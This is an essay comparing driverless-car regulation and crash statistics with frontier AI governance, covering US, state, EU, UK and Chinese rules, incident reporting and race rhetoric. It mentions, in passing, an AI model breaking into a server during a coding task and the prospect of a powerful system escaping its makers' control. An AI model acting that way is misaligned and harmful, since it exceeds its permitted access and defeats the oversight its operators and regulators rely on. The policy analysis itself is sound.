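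Crash counts vary by chance even when the danger stays the same, typically by about the square root of the count. For the difference between 280 and 350 crashes, this random variation is about 25, the square root of the combined total of 630. The gap of 70 is 2.8 times as large. A gap of about twice the random variation is enough to limit false alarms to one in 20. The extra margin gives the study 80% "power", so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

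At its average rate, Waymo would have to drive about 420 million miles in each state to have 280 injury crashes there. Its whole fleet has driven 271 million miles in five cities. A much larger difference would be detectable in fewer miles, so the existing data make it unlikely that Arizona's rules have made Waymo's cars several times more dangerous than California's have.

More miles would solve only part of the problem, because the rules are entangled with the company, the city and the year.

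Crash rates probably depend most on the company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared fleets in San Francisco, all under California's rules. In 2022 and 2023, Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes of any severity per million miles. Cruise's had 58.6 in its unpaid pilot and 63.9 in its paid service. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 in 2020, though they may not have reported every minor crash. The samples were small, with 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, and only two of Cruise's crashes injured anyone. Still, luck alone is very unlikely to explain a fourfold difference between two companies with permits from the same agencies.

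Crash rates also differ between cities, as the human rates show, and between years. In Phoenix, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by 37% between 2023 and 2024, although Arizona's rules stayed the same. The drop is based on only 30 crashes, but it is larger than the 25% difference between states that our hypothetical study was designed to detect. If one state allows driverless cars two years before another, comparing their first years of service would partly compare old software with new.

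Rules in one state can also affect cars in another. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company stopped using freeways everywhere. Waymo's good record in Phoenix may therefore be partly due to California's rules, and it doesn't show that Arizona could safely admit any company that signs a declaration. Bad records need the same caution. The death in Tempe happened in a lenient state, but Uber was testing the same software under a permit in San Francisco. The Xiaomi crash involved driver assistance, so it is weak evidence about how China licenses robotaxis.

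A better test would compare one company's crash record before and after a state changed its rules, using a state that kept its rules as a control. Texas began enforcing its authorisation requirement in May 2026, while Arizona kept its existing system. But Waymo's entire record in Austin contains only about 11 injury crashes, so this test will need several more years of driving data.

### Does delay cost lives?

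If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each month that a regulator keeps them off the road leads to injuries the cars would have prevented. Waymo's figures imply that its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figures imply about 1.2. At those rates, a thousand taxis that each drive 40,000 miles a year would prevent roughly 50 to 125 injury crashes a year. The people hurt by a delay are easy to overlook, because nobody can identify them.

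RAND, an American policy research institute, modelled the effects of releasing driverless cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers, compared with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the findings, the earlier release could prevent more harm.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a town. Cars that are 10% safer are ready now, and cars that are 80% safer will be ready in five years. If the town replaces all its cars now and upgrades them when the safer ones arrive, it prevents 10 injuries a year for five years, or 50 in total, and still gets the safer cars as soon as it would have by waiting.

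One assumption in the example is that early release doesn't postpone the better cars. If a scandal delayed them by a year, the town would suffer 70 injuries they would have prevented, more than the 50 that early release had prevented. This is a realistic danger, since Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes each collapsed after one notorious crash.

The other assumption is that the first cars are safer. San Francisco admitted Waymo and Cruise at about the same time, and Cruise crashed four times as often as Waymo. Cruise nevertheless claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million miles. It used a human baseline of about 65 crashes per million miles, more than four times the rate that Chen and Shladover found for Uber drivers. A regulator that accepted each company's own comparison would have concluded that both fleets were preventing injuries.

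The benefit also depends on which journeys the taxis replace. A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk adds a car to the road. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised traffic by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo is right that the danger is small, but its arithmetic is wrong. At its claimed injury rate, each mile that a Waymo takes over from a human driver offsets the risk of four to five extra Waymo miles. For a fleet that is only 10% safer than human drivers, one extra mile for every nine it takes over would cancel the benefit.

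Permits have probably delayed few benefits so far. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. In 2020 and 2021 it drove only about 400,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. Even if California's rules caused the whole two-year gap, the same number of miles in San Francisco would have prevented two or three injury crashes by Waymo's own figures. San Francisco then caught up quickly. Waymo drove 13.5 million miles there in 2024, compared with 6.5 million in Phoenix in 2023. California now accounts for 55% of all Waymo's driverless miles.

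Now that Waymo can supply thousands of driverless cars, a blanket ban on them would be hard to justify on safety grounds. A regulator could still check a newcomer without delaying it for long, because 250 taxis could cover ten million miles in a year. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes by Waymo's method or 15 by the IIHS's. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about seven by the first method or three by the second, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

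The regulator would need the company's mileage as well as its crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current federal reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend standard monthly mileage reports for each location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

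## What carries over to frontier AI

Robotaxi companies in Britain and Germany wanted legislation because they couldn't launch without a new law. Developers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can release a frontier AI model without an official's prior approval, so a new law mostly gives them new duties. This may explain why ministers who wanted their countries to lead in driverless cars wrote laws, while politicians and companies have mostly used leadership rhetoric about AI to argue for removing or postponing rules.

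### Permission to release a model

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. National Law Review's *Winning the Race* (2025) contrasts Biden's emphasis on reducing risk with the deregulation that followed. In July, Trump's advisers opened the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by claiming that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance". TIME reported that Trump said at the launch that the country would do "whatever it takes to lead".

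The rest of the plan was milder than its opening. Officials promised to remove red tape and told agencies to consider limiting AI funding for states with restrictive rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. They also wanted a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

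Trump was less tolerant of the states in an executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win the race. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also wanted a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or a state's own use of AI.

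Leadership rhetoric explains this order better than it explains most of the car rules, because Trump cited the race as the reason for specific measures. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's law as the test case.

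Congress has not overridden the states either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In June 2026 a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat published a draft that would override state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the leading developers would have to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). As of 4 November, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, 張 (2026) noted in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

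The administration has since become more interested in checking models before release. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models first. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of policy. The review is voluntary, and officials cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). It focuses on the models most capable of cyberattacks, so fear of this capability probably drove the change. Chinese ministries had similarly restricted driver assistance while promoting the country's car industry.

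The two states with the strictest American rules so far both considered stricter ones first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't require models to pass any test.

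New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Their version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the technology industry lobbied, Governor Kathy Hochul sought to scale the bill back, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The final law does not include that ban. Hochul still said that New York was "once again leading the nation", according to CIO Dive. She used leadership rhetoric to promote a law that was weaker than the one legislators had passed, though stricter than having no law.

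The European Union regulates frontier models directly. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, without postponing the duties for frontier models. It wanted to make Europe more competitive, but the technical standards were also late, which would have justified some delay anyway.

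In July 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful AI models and then postponed the bill, while ministers spoke of Britain making AI and not just using it. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if developers agree.

China set out in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but it also requires checks before some AI services launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Before the rules took effect, officials exempted systems that the public cannot use and dropped a requirement that everything a model generates be true. The assessments mostly cover political and other forbidden content, so passing one reveals little about whether a model could help someone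 build a weapon.

### What developers must report

California, New York and the EU all require reports of serious AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires them without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice turns that requirement into specific deadlines. The table compares these rules with the federal order for driverless cars.

| Rule | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
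| US crash reporting for driverless cars | Five days for serious crashes | Monthly files on individual crashes |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Reports exempt from public records law |
| EU code of practice, since August 2025 | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No duty to publish reports |

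New York's reporting deadline is shorter than the American deadline for driverless cars, but the state defines incidents narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves death or serious injury to "more than fifty people" or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer must also report smaller events, such as a loss of control over a model, if they cause death or bodily injury.

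Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody has been hurt yet. The thieves can now run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. The New York law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The EU code treats the theft as a serious security breach, which the developer should report within five days. New York has the stricter deadline for some events, but in this case EU officials would learn of the theft while they could still prepare for any harm.

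The penalties are modest. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a third state law, in Illinois, starts in 2027. New York's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

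### Who would pay

Liability law has changed less. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the harm and order the developer to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, in the same week that US Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against "onerous regulation" of AI. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators, and it must have prepared the decision before Vance spoke, so the timing is only weak evidence that American rhetoric influenced the withdrawal.

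The new EU product liability rules remain, and they cover AI systems as well as driving software, but they protect individuals, not businesses. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely on other national law to recover its lost income.

American legislators have proposed both narrowing and expanding AI developers' liability. The RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects. Neither has become law, and both will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Officials also promised in the Action Plan to review earlier Federal Trade Commission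 investigations for liability theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

Britain and Germany make an insurer or keeper pay the victim of a driverless car first, whatever went wrong in the software. This would be hard to copy for frontier AI because a car has a number plate and compulsory insurance, but a phishing email does not show which model wrote it. Legislators could still use the approach where a known company runs an AI system for customers, such as a system that controls machinery.

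### Reporting and replacement rules

The car evidence strongly supports keeping incident reporting when other rules are relaxed. Even an American administration that wanted fewer rules kept crash reporting, and loosening it saved each company only about $14,000 a year. New York's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the cost of reporting can hardly determine whether such a company keeps its lead.

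Trump's December order puts some AI reporting at risk. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. A good federal standard could improve on three state laws, as the national crash files show, but a weak one could leave officials with less information than they have now.

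AI incidents are harder to recognise than crashes. A dented car shows that something happened, but a developer may have to decide whether a model that broke into a server during a coding task was out of control or following a badly written instruction. Reporting rules for AI therefore need a list of events that developers must report even if nobody is hurt, including near misses and the theft of model weights. Developers also have no obvious equivalent of miles driven, though they could report how many tasks their models carry out.

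Governments should also avoid removing requirements before replacements exist. With cars, the damage from doing so has been limited so far, because most of the standards NHTSA wants to drop are obsolete for driverless cars.

With AI, the gap has already lasted longer and affected rules that were not obsolete. Biden's order required developers to share the results of safety tests, which are just as relevant to newer models. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and announced the voluntary review 16 months later. Officials finished the framework for that review in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the meantime, some developers voluntarily shared test results with the government.

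In the December order, Trump also called for action against state laws "until such a national standard exists". It would be more sensible to set the national standard first. His complaint about 50 conflicting sets of rules has some merit for AI in general, since states regulate everything from hiring software to chatbots, but it is weaker for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and a company that complies with one has already done much of what the others require.

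### Power to stop a model

California's freeway ban on Waymo was useful because the DMV could quickly stop one kind of driving and leave the rest of the service running.

No American authority has a similar power over frontier models under the federal review or the state laws. New York can fine a developer, and Governor Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The European Commission can already order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that breaks the AI Act. Chinese officials can order a service offline.

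Suspending a model that runs on its developer's own computers is easier than recalling a car. The developer can switch it off for every customer within minutes, or disable a single ability. But thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and a sudden stop could cause harm. This happened on a smaller scale when about a hundred robotaxis stalled together in Wuhan. A regulator would therefore need options short of a full shutdown, such as stopping new customers from using a dangerous feature.

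Car regulators can correct a mistake through a recall, but nobody can recall or suspend an AI model once its weights are public. Anyone may have copied them, and users can remove safeguards or ignore updates. The Action Plan encourages developers to release open weights because start-ups and researchers can adapt them, and officials hope that American models will become a world standard. These are real benefits, but because a release can't be reversed, a check beforehand matters more for open-weight models than for driverless cars.

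### Checking the company's account

When Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, California officials learned of it from another agency. A crash on a city street usually leaves other evidence, including witnesses, police reports, hospital records and sometimes another driver's camera.

An AI developer may hold the only record of what its model did. A bank that is hacked might find traces of an automated attack but be unable to tell which model carried it out. For open models, even the developer has no logs. Independent evidence is therefore more valuable and harder to get for AI than for cars.

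Developers have given officials some reason to want it. According to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly state at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 how likely their systems were to cause a catastrophe. They also could not promise to block the release of a model that had not passed an independent safety test. The first answer is not a sign of bad faith, because honest experts may well be unable to quantify such a risk. The second is more serious because it concerns what the companies will do.

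New York is setting up a university centre to evaluate advanced models independently and help review the safety frameworks companies submit. It hopes to bring together more than 80 researchers. The centre could avoid the weakness of Arizona's written statements, which the state government had no process for checking, but only if it gets access to the models and not just to documents about them. After a serious incident, officials should also receive the original logs of the model's actions and instructions.

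### Writing the safety threshold into law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act holds driverless cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver. That standard is hard to measure, but most people know roughly what it means. It also prevents companies from choosing an easier comparison, as Cruise did when it claimed its cars crashed less often than ride-hail drivers.

Frontier AI has no baseline comparable to human drivers. No group of licensed people does everything a general-purpose model does, and comparing a model with one profession would miss many of the dangers. New York's definition of catastrophic risk specifies which harm matters, but not how unlikely that harm must be before a developer may release a model. Developers set that level in their own safety frameworks. Whether the New York law applies depends on the amount of computing used in training, which measures a model's size,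 not its safety.

Federal officials are developing their own classified benchmarks for the June 2026 review, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*. Secrecy is reasonable for test questions about weapons, since publishing them could teach people what to try. The government could still publish the level of ability that would trigger extra safeguards. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether two developers face the same standard or whether officials have relaxed it.

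Counting disasters would not provide a threshold either. Suppose we want to be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% per developer per year. By the same arithmetic that we used for fatal crashes, this would take

3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 developer-years

without a catastrophe. Six developers would need 50 years to provide them, and would have replaced their models many times by then. The calculation also treats the years as independent, although one widely copied method of attack could work against all six.

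In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey defends transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a general threshold. British legislators put a general threshold for driverless cars in the Act and left the details to guidance that ministers can revise. An AI law could similarly require that a model give a novice no significant help with building a biological weapon beyond what existing sources provide, and leave specialists to update the tests. Such a law would cover only dangers that legislators had thought of, so it would also need a general duty of care.

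### Waiting for an accident

Visible accidents changed car policy, but unevenly. Chinese officials tightened control of driver assistance within weeks of the Xiaomi crash, while Arizona kept its rules for tests with safety drivers after the Tempe crash.

Relying on this pattern would be much riskier with AI. A driverless car that fails usually injures people on one street, and the regulator can investigate before the fleet grows. A model's first widely visible failure could affect many countries, and stolen or open weights would remain in circulation afterwards. Other harms, such as thousands of slightly more convincing frauds, may never produce a single shocking event because each victim sees only one of them.

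Trump's June 2026 order suggests that a government can also change course because of what a model can do, before it harms anyone. Laboratory demonstrations are less persuasive to voters than a fatal crash, but legislators can act on them earlier. Legislators could also agree in advance on what will happen after a serious incident, such as an automatic pause on new releases of the affected model during the investigation, so that ministers don't have to improvise a response.

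### Is race rhetoric itself dangerous?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one. Talk alone can discourage cooperation and careful debate, and may start a race that did not exist. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict between states more likely. Winning is also dangerous because it could put great power in very few hands. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ask researchers to describe AI in other ways that encourage cooperation.

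The think tank CNAS (2019) similarly argues, from a national security perspective, that each country has more to fear from rushing out unsafe systems than from falling behind. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and questions whether going fast is good even for a selfish competitor. Racing makes sense only if winning is worthwhile, and building the first powerful system brings no advantage if it would escape its makers' control.

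Some evidence supports the claim that the rhetoric harms cooperation. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety measures, though this is one remark relayed by an American researcher. According to the same article, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention human-level or superhuman AI, so American politicians may have misunderstood China's goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so it is not independent support for his earlier paper.

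People on the other side argue that losing the lead would itself be dangerous. *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), a strategy paper from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, includes a warning that ceding AI leadership would threaten the international order that America supports. Marc Andreessen, whose firm opposed California's bill, calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to stay ahead by restricting China's access to chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, believes the real threat to AI safety is another nation setting the global standard.

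Several of these people would profit from government contracts or lighter rules, but they could still be right. Their strongest argument is that a leader can take the time to test carefully only if its rivals are far behind. Slides from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2019), where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked, also acknowledge that competition can drive innovation, which may include better safety methods.

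A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are competing, and only the first powerful model matters. The careless developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The careful developer's has a 2% chance if it completes all its tests, and each developer is equally likely to finish first. The overall chance of disaster is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

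Now the careful developer skips some tests, which raises its chance of finishing first to 70%. If this also raises its own risk to 3%, the overall chance falls to 5.1%, and hurrying was right. If it raises its own risk to 6%, the overall chance rises to 7.2%. The break-even point for its own risk is about 4.3%. Whether hurrying is right depends on how much speed the developer gains, how much safety it gives up, and whether its rival is so much worse. Each developer tends to believe that it is the careful one, which makes hurrying look better to all of them than it is.

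In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord uses a simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very little safety, because all of them have better options, such as agreeing to share safety research or drawing lots to decide who drops out. But companies will look for such bargains only if they recognise the danger, and Cruise's misleading comparison shows how badly a company can misjudge its own safety.

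### Which side the car evidence helps

The history of driverless cars supports critics of race rhetoric mainly on one point, that safety rules seldom decided who led. Waymo leads the industry despite California's strict permits. Cheap vehicles in China and unfinished ones in Germany probably mattered more than either country's rules.

Money and computing power may matter in the same way for AI. Transformer notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Suppose skipping tests raised the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to only 52%. Hurrying would then do more harm than good if it raised that developer's own risk from 2% to more than about 2.3%. A month of government review could still matter if two developers were only weeks apart, so the comparison with driverless cars is more reliable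 for light requirements such as incident reporting than for long delays before release.

The evidence from driverless cars is much weaker for the claim that race rhetoric usually leads to unsafe rules. In most of the cases examined here, the rhetoric changed a rule's timing or presentation more than its content. Michigan made manufacturers accept liability, Britain raised its safety threshold, and China wrote binding standards, all while their politicians wanted to lead in driverless cars. Race rhetoric may have a larger effect on AI because developers don't need legislation to launch, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act show that politicians can pass safety laws despite it.

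Waymo's record gives some support to the case for taking the lead quickly. If a technology already prevents injuries, delaying it also hurts people, and the same could be true of an AI system that finds new drugs or repairs security holes. But Waymo could use records from millions of miles of driving to show that its cars prevent injuries. A developer that claims a similar benefit for a frontier model would have to explain how anyone could check it.

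Evidence from driverless cars cannot resolve the most important disagreement about frontier AI, which is over what happens if the wrong country or company wins. Nobody in Hamburg was in danger because Phoenix had robotaxis first, and German officials could learn from the Tempe crash without a similar crash in Germany. A country that falls behind in frontier AI might face cyberattacks or weapons made with another country's models, however careful its own laws are. Governments therefore have a reason to care about who leads, and perhaps to restrict chips or guard model weights. They still have little reason to abolish incident reports, because reporting takes so little effort that dropping it would hardly speed up anyone's work.
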